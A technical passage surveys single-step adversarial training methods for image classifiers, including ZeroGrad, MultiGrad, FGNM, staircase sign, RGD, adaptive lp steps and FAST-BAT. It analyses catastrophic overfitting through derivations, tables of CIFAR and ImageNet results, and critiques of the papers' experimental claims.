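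The step is still discontinuous, because a coordinate jumps by ε when its gradient entry crosses either threshold, t or −t. This jump is half as large as a sign flip. If the entries are normally distributed and the gradient turns slightly, about 1.8 times as many entries cross these thresholds as would cross zero, and the total squared movement of the perturbation is 55% less than with the sign function. The derivative is still zero between jumps.

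The theoretical argument for the method is weaker than the method itself. *ZeroGrad* notes that at a minimum of the FGSM-attacked loss, the direct weight gradient must cancel the implicit term, and that the implicit term is infinite if a gradient entry is exactly zero. It concludes that weight updates become huge near such a minimum. But the direct weight gradient stays finite, because it is an ordinary gradient at the attacked image. A more natural conclusion is that the loss jumps at that point, so the point is not a minimum in the usual sense.

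The weights changed sharply in the epoch of the collapse, but a large update could be either the cause or the consequence. A small experiment in the paper's appendix tests this more directly by capping the weight updates and leaving the sign step unchanged. With a cap of 0.06, three runs were stable at 45.5% robust accuracy under PGD with 50 steps (PGD-50), but clean accuracy was only 69.0%. With a cap of 0.10, the best run reached 48.5% robust accuracy, but the average was 31.1% with a standard deviation of 22, which would result if one of three runs collapsed to zero. Capping the updates therefore helps, but the collapse can still happen when the cap is loose enough for good clean accuracy.

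Better support comes from comparing the signs of FGSM's perturbation with those of ten-step PGD on an FGSM-trained network. Before the collapse, the signs were opposite in 17.6% of coordinates. When ZeroGrad ignored the smallest 40% of gradient entries, only 6.5% of all coordinates were still perturbed in the opposite direction. This implies that about 28% of the small entries disagreed with PGD, compared with only 11% of the large ones. After the collapse, both rates were close to half, so an entry's magnitude was almost useless for predicting whether its sign was reliable.

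### Dropping the coordinates that change sign

Not every small entry is unreliable, so the same paper proposes a second method, MultiGrad, which checks the signs directly. It takes the gradient at N random points in the box, usually three, and moves only the coordinates where all N signs agree:

$$\delta_i=\begin{cases}\varepsilon\,s_i & \text{if every draw gives the same sign } s_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

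Each perturbation still jumps by ε when one of the draws changes sign, but its average over the draws varies continuously if the probability of a positive sign does.

After the collapse, MultiGrad's perturbation opposed PGD's in 12.8% of coordinates, which is close to the rate expected by chance. Three random gradient signs would all agree a quarter of the time, and half of those agreements would have the wrong sign, which gives 12.5%. The figure therefore doesn't support *ZeroGrad*'s conclusion that the two attacks are similar. On a collapsed network, MultiGrad is probably leaving most coordinates unchanged and perturbing the rest in random directions.

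### Training with ZeroGrad and MultiGrad

Both methods were tested by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 30 epochs. The clean and PGD accuracies below come from two random seeds. For comparison, *ZeroGrad* quotes the AutoAttack figures for the random start and GradAlign. The times are for 30 epochs on one graphics card.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-50, 10 restarts | AutoAttack | Minutes |
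|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 22.5 |
| ZeroGrad | 81.6% | 47.6% | 43.5% | 22.6 |
| MultiGrad | 81.4% | 47.9% | 44.4% | 43.9 |
| GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 44.5% | 87.9 |
| Two-step PGD | 82.2% | 48.4% | – | 33.8 |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.9% | 50.0% | – | 124.2 |

On this data set, ZeroGrad's lead of 2.5 points over the random start shrinks to 0.3 under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is 2.7 points lower. MultiGrad keeps a lead of 1.2 points, but two-step PGD takes less time and does better under PGD-50. MultiGrad can compute its extra gradients in parallel on several graphics cards, while PGD has to take its steps one after another.

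The stronger claim for ZeroGrad is that it stabilizes training with almost no extra computation. On CIFAR-100, FGSM with a random start and a step of 1.25ε collapsed to 0%, while ZeroGrad reached 25.1% under PGD-50. But just shortening the FGSM step to ε also prevented the collapse and gave 23.8%.

The quantile q needs retuning whenever the setting changes. It was 0.45 for CIFAR-100, for a wide residual network and for CIFAR-10 runs of 102 epochs, and 0.7 for SVHN, where much of each image is background. Ignoring more entries than necessary lowers robustness. On CIFAR-10, raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 cut PGD-50 accuracy from 48.0% to 46.0%.

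At 16/255 neither method works well. MultiGrad collapsed at its usual step size, and ZeroGrad needed a shorter step and a q of 0.6 to reach 19.3%, compared with a reported 28.9% for GradAlign. ZeroGrad with two attack steps reached about 28%.

### Rescaled and ranked gradients

Cheng and colleagues drop the sign completely. Their fast gradient non-sign method (FGNM) multiplies the raw gradient by a factor that gives it the same Euclidean length as the sign step:

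$$\delta=\Pi_\varepsilon(\alpha\,\zeta\,g),\qquad \zeta=\frac{\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2}{\|g\|_2}.$$

An entry of typical size moves by α, and the others move in proportion until they reach the edge of the box. A second version chooses ζ so that the K-th smallest entry moves by exactly α, which lengthens or shortens the whole step. Under an ℓp budget with p between 2 and infinity, larger entries also move further, but less than proportionally.

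The staircase sign method uses only the rank of each entry. It sorts the absolute entries into K groups of equal size and multiplies the sign step by a weight for each group:

$$\frac1K,\ \frac3K,\ \dots,\ \frac{2K-1}{K}.$$

The weights average 1. With K = 64, the paper's setting, they range from 0.016 to 1.98, so an entry that changes sign moves its coordinate only 1/64 as far as in FGSM. Many small jumps at the boundaries between groups replace the single large jump. The result is nearly continuous, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so differentiating through it would be as useless as differentiating through the sign function.

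The table below compares these rules for a single step with the full budget. The first two columns are for the earlier gradient (1, 0.1, 0.01, −0.001), and the third is for a gradient with normally distributed entries. Increases in the linearised loss are relative to the sign step.

| Attack step | Movement, in units of ε | Rise, four entries | Rise, normal entries | Remaining jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
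| Sign | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 100% | 100% | 2ε at zero |
| tanh, with τ the mean absolute entry | (1.00, 0.35, 0.04, −0.004) | 93% | 82% | only if the whole gradient vanishes |
| ZeroGrad, q = 0.5, no noise | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 99% | 80% | ε at the threshold |
| FGNM, equal length before clipping | (1, 0.20, 0.02, −0.002) | 92% | 86% | only if the whole gradient vanishes |
| Staircase (K = 4 for four entries, otherwise 64) | (1, 1, 0.75, −0.25) | 99.7% | 93% | 2ε/K between groups |

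The sign step is unbeatable on this measure, so the case for FGNM and the staircase sign rests on attacks against real networks.

Cheng and colleagues attacked fixed ImageNet classifiers using 1,000 images, ten attack steps and a total perturbation limit of 16 brightness levels. Success on the attacked network was already close to 100%, so only transfer to other networks could improve. Transfer success from one Inception network to another rose from 29.4% with the sign function to 41.9% with the equal-length version and 48.7% with the adjustable one.

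The first gain is more informative because it probably comes from the better direction of the equal-length steps. On that network, these steps were 8% shorter than the sign steps after clipping, and their cosine with the gradient was 0.98, compared with 0.63 for the sign steps. The adjustable version's steps were 73% longer than the sign steps, so its additional gain can't be attributed to direction alone.

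When the attack also used momentum, which accumulates gradients over steps, the equal-length version gained almost nothing on ordinarily trained targets. Clipping affected 15% of the entries by the last step, compared with 0.8% without momentum. A single FGNM step that uses the full budget would clip about 32% of normally distributed entries, so these multi-step results are little evidence of how well FGNM would replace FGSM.

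There is some evidence that the staircase sign makes attacks stronger when the attacker has full access to the network. *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* tested it on three ImageNet networks that are hard to fool even with such access. The aim was to make each network output a chosen wrong label in 20 attack steps, changing no pixel value by more than 16 brightness levels. The staircase sign raised average success from 10.1% to 19.9%. Neither this paper nor that of Cheng and colleagues trains a network with its attack step, so neither shows how its step would affect adversarial training.

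### A perturbation that remembers how far it was pushed

Removing the sign from PGD usually makes the attack worse. Yang and colleagues blame the clipping after each step, which discards the differences in magnitude that the raw gradient was meant to keep. Their raw gradient descent (RGD) stores an unclipped perturbation h and clips it only when computing the gradient and at the end:

$$h_{k+1}=h_k+\alpha\,\nabla_x\ell(x+\Pi_\varepsilon(h_k),y;\theta),\qquad \delta=\Pi_\varepsilon(h_K).$$

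Suppose early gradients push a coordinate of h to 5ε, and later ones pull it back by ε per step. Ordinary PGD stops the coordinate at ε, so the first pull brings it to 0. In RGD, the perturbation stays on the boundary for four more steps while h falls from 5ε to ε. Weak late gradients therefore can't easily undo strong early ones in RGD. Optimisation theory calls this lazy projection.

The hidden perturbation makes no difference to a single step. One RGD step from zero is the clipped raw gradient, and α is still difficult to choose. Zhang and colleagues do use a clipped raw-gradient step for single-step training in their bi-level method.

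Yang and colleagues compared seven-step attacks with tuned step sizes on fixed networks, covering 19 combinations of network and budget. RGD was at least as strong as PGD in all of them, but it lowered robust accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points more than PGD did. The gap narrowed with more steps. On one ResNet-18 at 8/255, robust accuracy was 42.9% under RGD and 43.2% under PGD, even though RGD left 29% of pixel values inside the box, compared with 13% for PGD. The strongest attack on a real network therefore doesn't have to push every pixel to the edge. RGD's gains in transfer were much larger, from 65.7% to 79.7% in one CIFAR-10 case.

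In adversarial training the reported gains are far bigger. These runs used CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the figures are robust accuracy under ten-step PGD:

| Network | Attack steps in training | PGD training | RGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5 | 29.3% | 44.7% |
| ResNet | 10 | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| WideResNet | 5 | 37.9% | 52.2% |
| WideResNet | 10 | 48.3% | 52.2% |
| Plain convolutional network | 5 | 26.0% | 42.8% |
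| Plain convolutional network | 10 | 41.4% | 43.0% |

An attack that is at most about one point stronger on a fixed network seems unlikely to produce a network that is 15 points more robust. The PGD baselines look suspiciously low. The ResNet trained with ten-step PGD reached 38.2%, while the one in the earlier ZeroGrad comparison reached 50.0% under a stronger test. The networks and training schedules differ, so the comparison is rough, but much of the gain may come from a poorly tuned baseline. Gradient masking may also explain the gain, because Yang and colleagues tested the trained networks only with ten-step PGD. Testing them with AutoAttack could show whether the robustness is real.

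## The ℓp attack step between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

The attack steps described so far keep the ℓ∞ budget and change how the step uses the gradient within it. Mehouachi and Jabari instead use an ℓp budget, where p can be anywhere from 2 to infinity. Their step still maximises the linearised loss exactly within the ℓp ball, and p alone controls how much of the gradient's magnitude information the perturbation keeps.

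### Deriving the step

The problem is to choose δ so that Σ gᵢδᵢ is as large as possible while ‖δ‖_p is at most ε. At the best δ, every coordinate must earn the same return on the budget it uses. Moving coordinate i a little further raises the linearised loss at the rate |gᵢ| and uses up the budget at a rate proportional to |δᵢ|^(p−1), so |δᵢ| must be proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)). For the dual exponent q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1, the power 1/(p−1) equals q − 1. Scaling the result to use the whole budget gives

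$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1},$$

and the linearised loss rises by ε‖g‖_q. At p = 2, q is also 2 and the step is εg/‖g‖₂, the normalised gradient. As p grows, q − 1 falls towards 0, every non-zero entry raised to that power tends to 1, and only the sign remains.

The formula is older than its use against catastrophic overfitting. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) already derived it, with FGSM as the limit, and *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives it as a lemma. For the gradient (1, 0.1, 0.01, −0.001) it produces these steps:

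| p | Step, in units of ε | Euclidean length | Cosine with g | Rise in linearised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.99, 0.10, 0.01, −0.001) | 1.00ε | 1.00 | 1.01ε |
| 8 | (0.99, 0.71, 0.51, −0.37) | 1.37ε | 0.77 | 1.07ε |
| 32 | (1.00, 0.93, 0.86, −0.80) | 1.80ε | 0.61 | 1.10ε |
| ∞ (sign) | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2.00ε | 0.55 | 1.11ε |

No entry of a vector can exceed its ℓp norm, so all these steps fit inside the ℓ∞ box without clipping. The rise hardly changes here because one entry makes up most of the gradient. For a gradient with 3,072 normally distributed entries, the rise shrinks far more, to 79% of the sign step's at p = 32, 38% at p = 8 and about 2% at p = 2.

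Mehouachi and Jabari reach the formula by a different route. They assume that the loss is convex in the perturbation, so its maximum lies on the boundary of the ball. The worst perturbation then satisfies the same formula with the gradient taken at the attacked image. It is therefore a fixed point, meaning that the formula maps it to itself, and the ℓp step is one iteration from δ = 0. For p = 2, they prove that further iterations converge to a unique fixed point if 2ε‖H‖/‖g‖₂ is below 1, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. In this view, GradAlign's penalty keeps the gradient's direction stable, which brings the first iteration closer to the fixed point.

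They support the convexity assumption with plots of the loss around individual CIFAR-10 images after one and ten epochs of training. The assumption can't hold on a collapsed network. A convex loss never falls below its linear approximation, so a single step would always raise it by at least ε‖g‖_q, but Lin links the collapse to "abnormal" examples, where the step lowers the loss. This matters little in practice because, as Mehouachi and Jabari acknowledge, a single step is the same under either convexity or linearity.

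### Continuous, but only just

With the other entries held fixed, the magnitude of δᵢ scales like |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)) near gᵢ = 0. At p = 2, δᵢ is therefore approximately linear in gᵢ there. For any larger finite p, δᵢ is continuous at gᵢ = 0 but has infinite slope, as did the derivative of the dual norm for the linear classifier.

At high p, the step's continuity makes little practical difference. The exponent at p = 32 is 1/31, so an entry one billionth the size of ‖g‖_q still moves its coordinate by about half of ε. The entry would have to shrink to 10⁻³¹ of the norm to move the coordinate by only a tenth of ε. When the last entry of the example changes from −0.001 to 0.001, its coordinate moves by 2ε under the sign step, 1.60ε at p = 32, 0.74ε at p = 8 and 0.002ε at p = 2. In the weight gradient during training, the p = 32 step would be hard to distinguish from a discontinuous one.

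Mehouachi and Jabari add a small constant c (10⁻¹² on ImageNet) to each |gᵢ| before taking the power, which avoids dividing by zero and bounds the slope on each side of zero. But their algorithm still multiplies the result by sign(gᵢ), which brings back the jump at zero. With this c, if ‖g‖_q is about 1 and p is 32, the coordinate jumps from −0.41ε to 0.41ε as gᵢ changes from negative to positive. Using gᵢ(|gᵢ| + c)^(q−2) instead of the signed power would bound the slope without creating a jump.

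The training update does not differentiate through the attack step, so it omits an implicit term that is generally nonzero. This term would be zero if the input gradient were the same at the clean and attacked images, because the step already maximises the linearised loss, and moving it along the surface of the ball does not change that loss to first order. The term grows as the gradient's direction changes between the two images, so omitting it matters most when the loss is strongly curved, as it is around a collapse.

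Including the term at high p would also cause a problem, because the implicit gradient would depend mostly on the coordinates that matter least to the attack. In the example at p = 32, a small change in the last gradient entry moves the last coordinate thousands of times as far as the same change in the first entry moves the first coordinate.

### Choosing p from the gradient

A fixed p has to suit every stage of training, so Mehouachi and Jabari also propose an adaptive version that recomputes p from the current gradient, using the angle between the gradient and the attack step. This angle is zero at p = 2 and, as they prove, grows with p up to the sign step's angle θ∞. The cosine of θ∞ is √(PR₁/d), where PR₁ is the participation ratio and d is the number of coordinates.

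The exact cosine is awkward to solve for p. For q close to 1 they use the approximation

$$\cos\theta_p\approx\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}_1}{d}}\,\big(1+(q-1)\,\Delta H\big),$$

where ΔH is the entropy gap. To define it, divide each absolute entry by their sum, ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁, so that the shares ρᵢ add up to 1 like probabilities. Then

$$\Delta H=-\frac1d\sum_i\ln\rho_i\;-\;\Big(-\sum_i\rho_i\ln\rho_i\Big).$$

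Both parts average −ln ρᵢ over the coordinates. The first average weights every coordinate equally, so tiny entries make it large. The average in brackets weights each coordinate by its share, so it is the Shannon entropy. If all entries have the same magnitude, the gap between the two averages is zero. The gap is ln 2, or about 0.69, for normally distributed entries and 3.20 for the four-coordinate example.

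Requiring the cosine to reach a threshold τ gives the rule for q:

$$q=1+\frac{\tau\sqrt{d/\mathrm{PR}_1}-1}{\Delta H},\qquad \tau=\cos\big((1-\beta)\,\theta_\infty\big).$$

The rule's single parameter, β, is the target fraction by which it narrows the angle between the sign step and the gradient. Setting β = 0 gives plain FGSM. In their main comparisons, Mehouachi and Jabari set β to 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and to 0.1 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

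Concentrated gradients are meant to get a lower p. With β = 0.01, normally distributed entries give p ≈ 143. If the logarithms of the magnitudes are normally distributed instead, with standard deviation 2, the participation ratio is under 2% of the coordinates and p falls to about 39. But the entropy gap also tends to grow as the entries become more unequal, and because it is in the denominator, this raises p. The four-coordinate gradient, with nearly all its magnitude in one entry, gets p ≈ 217, which is closer to the sign step than the value for normally distributed entries. Mehouachi and Jabari describe ΔH as shrinking at the onset of catastrophic overfitting, and it does fall in their measurements, but concentration doesn't imply that it will.

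They also use the participation ratio to explain why noise helps against catastrophic overfitting. Adding noise to a gradient with many tiny entries enlarges those entries, which spreads the gradient more evenly and reduces its angle to the sign step. Their supplementary proof requires the noise to be larger than many of the entries. Noise smaller than all of them slightly lowers the expected ratio. The proof covers noise added to the gradient, and they caution that noise added to the image may not have the same effect.

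### Results with fixed and adaptive p

The fixed-p experiments used wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18 variant on SVHN, all at 8/255 and without weight decay, dropout or noise. Raising p improved accuracy under PGD-50 until training collapsed. On CIFAR-10 the best values were between about 16 and 32, and training could still collapse at 32 or above. Results on CIFAR-100 were more sensitive to the choice of p. High values of p worked on SVHN, which is odd because in the same work random-start FGSM collapsed on SVHN at 6/255 but on CIFAR-10 only at 8/255. Mehouachi and Jabari conclude that uniformly lowering p delays the collapse but does not prevent it.

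With adaptive p they compared the method with N-FGSM. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, designed N-FGSM to add uniform noise of up to 2ε per pixel value, take an ordinary sign step from the noisy image and leave out the clipping to the budget. These are the robust accuracies of wide residual networks on CIFAR-10:

| Budget | ℓp step, PGD-50 | N-FGSM, PGD-50 | ℓp step, AutoAttack | N-FGSM, AutoAttack |
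|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 69.6% | 69.1% | 62.1% | 59.8% |
| 8/255 | 51.3% | 49.5% | 42.4% | 41.7% |
| 12/255 | 41.1% | 36.8% | 32.1% | 30.2% |
| 16/255 | 37.2% | 25.1% | 25.9% | 22.5% |

A lead of 12 points at 16/255 under PGD shrinks to 3.4 points under AutoAttack. Some gradient masking in the ℓp-trained networks could cause this. However, the table's PGD and AutoAttack results can't come from the same networks. At 8/255, random-start FGSM scored 0% under 50-step PGD and 35.8% under AutoAttack, and one network couldn't produce both scores, because PGD would already have fooled it on every image. Differences between the training runs may therefore account for part of the change.

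At small budgets, where training with the sign step doesn't collapse, the ℓp step improves robustness only slightly. Plain FGSM reached 61.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, half a point less than the ℓp step. The method helps mainly by keeping training stable at larger budgets.

Mehouachi and Jabari also trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at 8/255 and 16/255. None of these runs collapsed, although robust accuracy declined slightly late in training, the usual sign of robust overfitting. But in later runs with a ResNet-18, a different optimiser and β = 0.04, training on CIFAR-100 collapsed near the end, and Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger β in that setting.

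On ImageNet they started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it for 15 epochs. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.21% (54.72%) | 25.86% (48.50%) | 0.08% (48.55%) |
| FGSM with random start | 36.86% (56.29%) | 25.12% (50.81%) | 16.49% (47.67%) |
| N-FGSM | 38.07% (54.39%) | 26.28% (47.56%) | 17.12% (47.70%) |
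| Adaptive ℓp step | 37.94% (53.18%) | 28.35% (48.42%) | 19.79% (48.61%) |

Only the last row is new. Mehouachi and Jabari copied the other three from de Jorge and colleagues, so differences in code and optimiser settings could contribute to the 2.7-point lead over N-FGSM at 6/255. Those differences can't explain the gap between 0.08% and 19.79%, which shows that the ℓp step can train a network at a budget where plain FGSM failed. Random-start FGSM and N-FGSM, which both keep the sign function, also succeeded at that budget.

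### Smoothness or size

Lowering p makes the attack step smoother, turns it towards the gradient and shortens it. The shortening is easy to overlook because ε stays the same. In d dimensions, the Euclidean length of an ℓp step is at most ε·d^(1/2−1/p), compared with ε·√d for the sign step. For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, the ℓp step is therefore at most 78% as long as the sign step at p = 32, 37% at p = 8 and 1.8% at p = 2.

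The ℓp step reaches this limit when all gradient entries have the same magnitude, in which case it is a sign step with a smaller budget. At a nominal 8/255, the equivalent sign step is 6.2/255 for p = 32, 4.8/255 for p = 16 and 2.9/255 for p = 8. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, 6/255 was the largest budget at which plain FGSM did not collapse on CIFAR-10. The fixed-p experiments became unstable at around p = 32, roughly where we would expect it from the smaller budget alone. The networks and optimisers differed, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

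ImageNet fits the same account. With about 150,000 input values per image, the factor at p = 32 is 69%, which reduces 6/255 to at most 4.1/255, close to a budget at which plain FGSM was stable. The adaptive rule also shortens the step, and shortens it more when the gradient is concentrated, which is the warning sign it responds to. For the concentrated gradient above, where p ≈ 39, the perturbation is about 77% as long as the sign step, compared with about 94% for the normally distributed gradient.

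Mehouachi and Jabari make part of this argument themselves. They note that ℓ∞ perturbations are very far from the image in high dimensions, and they present lowering p as a way to reduce the effective number of dimensions. Their formula gives about 1,860 effective dimensions for CIFAR-10 at p = 32 and about 410 at p = 8.

The comparison that motivated Mehouachi and Jabari's method in *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* has the same confound in a more extreme form. A wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 collapsed, while one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255 remained stable. The ℓ∞ perturbation had a Euclidean length of 1.74, nearly 14 times the ℓ2 perturbation's 0.13. Mehouachi and Jabari do limit the observation to small perturbations.

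ℓ2 training also collapses when perturbations are larger. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) reports that single-step ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10 was stable at ε = 1.5 and collapsed at around 2. Plain FGSM's limit of 6/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of 1.30, and the next budget up, 7/255, to 1.52. Removing the sign therefore raised the tolerable length by about half at most, and possibly not at all. The paper also reports experiments with artificial class-specific patterns added to the images. As these patterns became easier to tell apart, ℓ2 training began to collapse at ε = 1.5 but stayed stable at ε = 1, so perturbation length affected stability even without the sign function.

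The size of the perturbation also matters when the attack keeps the sign function. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) trained models with random-start FGSM on separate subsets of CIFAR-10, grouped by the norm of their input gradients. A longer step made collapse more likely in every group, and the groups with the largest gradients collapsed first. This agrees with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation.

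Length can't be the whole explanation, because N-FGSM's perturbations are about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's if the noise and the signs are independent. But much of that extra length is random, and a random direction changes the loss far less than an adversarial one. When de Jorge and colleagues held the noise at ε and lengthened only the sign step, from 1.25ε to 1.5ε, robust accuracy fell from 49.68% to zero. The part of the perturbation that follows the gradient seems to be safe only up to a certain length, and noise can raise that limit.

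The most direct control would train with a sign step that has, image by image, the same Euclidean length as the ℓp step. It would replace δ by

$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt d}\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

If this training were just as stable and as robust under AutoAttack, the result could be explained without the continuity or the better angle. Steps of equal length may not be equally strong attacks, so a second run should use a sign step of size ε‖g‖_q/‖g‖₁, which matches the rise in the linearised loss instead. For normally distributed gradients at p = 32, the two step sizes are nearly equal, at 6.1/255 and 6.3/255. They can differ more for concentrated gradients. In the four-coordinate example, the sign step would shrink to 90% of its size when matched by length and to 99% when matched by the rise in loss.

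Even if the ℓp step and these controls gave different results, smoothness might not be the cause, because the ℓp step also preserves some of the gradient's magnitudes. Rounding the step's magnitudes to a modest number of levels, as the staircase sign does, would barely change its length and angle but would make its derivative zero between jumps. If the rounded step trained equally well, the magnitudes would explain the difference and continuity would be irrelevant.

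Adjusting the constant c is an easy way to approximate the shortened sign step. When c is much larger than every gradient entry, all the magnitudes become nearly equal and the ℓp step turns into a sign step of size ε·d^(−1/p). Mehouachi and Jabari varied c on CIFAR-10 and found an intermediate range that improved stability without lowering accuracy, but they did not use the experiment to separate the effect of the step's size from that of its smoothness. They also trained a control with the full-length sign step.

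## Bi-level training that differentiates through the attack

Single-step training usually treats the perturbation as a constant when it updates the weights. Bi-level optimisation makes it possible to include the way the perturbation responds to the weights. It nests one problem inside another: the outer problem chooses the weights, and the inner problem chooses the perturbation for those weights. Each has its own objective:

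$$\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta,\delta^*(\theta))\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta^*(\theta)=\arg\min_{\delta\in C}\ \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,\delta).$$

Here ℓ_tr is the training loss on the attacked image, ℓ_atk is the attacker's objective, and C is the set of allowed perturbations. *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2025) notes that setting ℓ_atk = −ℓ_tr gives the usual min-max problem. If the inner objective is strongly convex in δ, the inner problem has a single solution, and the outer gradient is the direct weight gradient plus the implicit term.

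When the two objectives are exact opposites and the attack is exact, the implicit term is zero wherever the perturbation has a derivative, as Danskin's theorem requires. The term is the product of the input gradient and the implicit gradient, and at least one of them is zero for each coordinate. If a coordinate is strictly inside its allowed range, its input gradient is zero at the optimum. If a non-zero gradient holds it at its limit, it stays there when the weights change slightly, so its implicit gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues argue that training cannot generally omit the term even with opposite objectives, because the budget constrains the attacker, but this is wrong under the conditions above. The implicit term matters when the attack is inexact, or when the attacker wants something other than a high training loss.

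### FGSM as a bi-level problem

Zhang and colleagues show that FGSM with a random start exactly solves a simplified inner problem. Let z be the starting perturbation and s the sign of the attack objective's gradient at z. The problem is

$$\min_{\delta\in C}\ \sum_i s_i(\delta_i-z_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta-z\|_2^2 .$$

The first term rewards movement against the sign, and the second penalises distance from z. Completing the square turns the sum into a squared distance from z − s/λ, so the solution is the projection of that point onto the budget. When ℓ_atk = −ℓ_tr, z is random noise and 1/λ = 1.25ε, this is the attack Wong and colleagues recommend. The derivative of the sign is zero almost everywhere, so the bi-level update reduces to the ordinary one.

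This problem is only loosely a linearised one, since its slopes are all ±1 instead of the real slopes of the loss. A true linear approximation without the quadratic term would also send every coordinate with a non-zero gradient to the boundary, so FGSM doesn't need a sign in the inner objective. The interesting change is to combine the real slopes with the quadratic term.

Robey, Latorre, Cevher and two co-authors object that the formulation is only "pseudo-bilevel". In a true bi-level problem, the weights alone determine the inner objective, whereas here it also depends on the random starting point, which changes at every iteration.

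### Deriving FAST-BAT

Zhang and colleagues call their method FAST-BAT, for fast bi-level adversarial training. It replaces the signs with the gradient itself. If g is the input gradient of the training loss at z, the attack becomes

$$\delta^*=\Pi_C\big(z+g/\lambda\big).$$

This is a clipped raw-gradient step with step size 1/λ. To differentiate it, Zhang and colleagues use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe an optimum under inequality constraints. The budget and the range of valid pixel values together confine each δᵢ between two limits, pᵢ and qᵢ. If G is the inner objective, the conditions say that

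$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial\delta_i}+\mu_i=0,$$

where the multiplier μᵢ is zero unless the coordinate is at a limit. A coordinate with a non-zero multiplier stays at its limit after a small change in the weights, so its derivative is zero. For a coordinate inside the limits, ∂G/∂δᵢ must remain zero as the weights change. Differentiating that equation gives

$$\frac{\partial^2G}{\partial\theta\,\partial\delta_i}+\sum_{j\ \text{inside}}\frac{\partial^2G}{\partial\delta_i\,\partial\delta_j}\,\frac{d\delta_j}{d\theta}=0 .$$

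Solving this in general means inverting a large matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. Zhang and colleagues avoid the inversion by assuming that the attack loss has no curvature in the input, on the grounds that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. The Hessian of G is then λ times the identity matrix, and the implicit gradient is

$$\frac{d\delta_i}{d\theta}=\begin{cases}\dfrac1\lambda\,\dfrac{\partial g_i}{\partial\theta} & \text{if } p_i<\delta_i<q_i,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

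The assumption holds automatically for the simplified inner problem, because a linear function has no curvature. Zhang and colleagues still make two other approximations. Their formula evaluates ∂gᵢ/∂θ at the attacked image, although the attack took its gradient at z. Their preferred z comes from a preliminary attack step and so also depends on the weights, but their derivation ignores this dependence.

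The weight update has separate learning rates for the direct and implicit parts:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha_1\nabla_\theta\ell_{\text{tr}}-\frac{\alpha_2}{\lambda}\sum_{i\ \text{inside}}\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial\theta}\,g'_i ,$$

where g′ is the input gradient at the attacked image. The total derivative would require α₂ = α₁. Zhang and colleagues instead set α₂/λ = 0.1α₁. At a budget of 8/255 they use λ = 255/5000 = 0.051, which makes α₂ about 0.005α₁. The update therefore includes only half a percent of the implicit term.

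Because ∂gᵢ/∂θ is also evaluated at the attacked image, the sum is the derivative of a simple expression. With δ held fixed, the whole update is a gradient step of size α₁ on

$$\ell_{\text{tr}}+0.05\sum_{i\ \text{inside}}(g'_i)^2 .$$

FAST-BAT in effect trains on a clipped raw-gradient attack and adds a small penalty on the input gradient, applied only to coordinates inside their limits. Zhang and colleagues present it as a method without explicit regularisation, but the computation is the same as training with this penalty.

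### Where the step saturates

Starting from z = 0, a coordinate reaches the boundary of the box when |gᵢ|/λ equals ε. At 8/255, this happens at

$$|g_i|=\lambda\varepsilon=\frac{255}{5000}\cdot\frac{8}{255}=0.0016 .$$

For gradient entries between −0.0016 and 0.0016, the perturbation is linear in the entry, with a slope of about 20. Every entry of larger magnitude moves its coordinate by the full ε, as the sign step does. For the gradient (1, 0.1, 0.01, −0.001), the step is ε(1, 1, 1, −0.625). Only the last coordinate contributes to the implicit term, and it contributes least to the attack.

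This step has the same problem as one with a fixed τ, because how closely it resembles the sign step depends on the scale of the gradient. If the gradient entries are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.16, fewer than 1% are small enough to leave a coordinate inside the box. The share is 8% with a standard deviation of 0.016 and 68% with 0.0016.

Starting from a preliminary step changes the threshold. If that step puts a coordinate at +ε, its entry in the second gradient must reach −0.0032 to move the coordinate to −ε.

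The clipped step is continuous but has corners, which can produce kinks in the attacked loss. For example, with the loss θδ and a single weight θ, the attack from z = 0 gives δ = θ/λ until |θ| reaches λε, and ±ε beyond that. The attacked loss is θ²/λ up to that point and ε|θ| after it, so its slope drops from 2ε to ε as θ rises through λε. The clipped step therefore produces two kinks with slope jumps of size ε, whereas the sign step produces a single kink at zero with a jump of 2ε.

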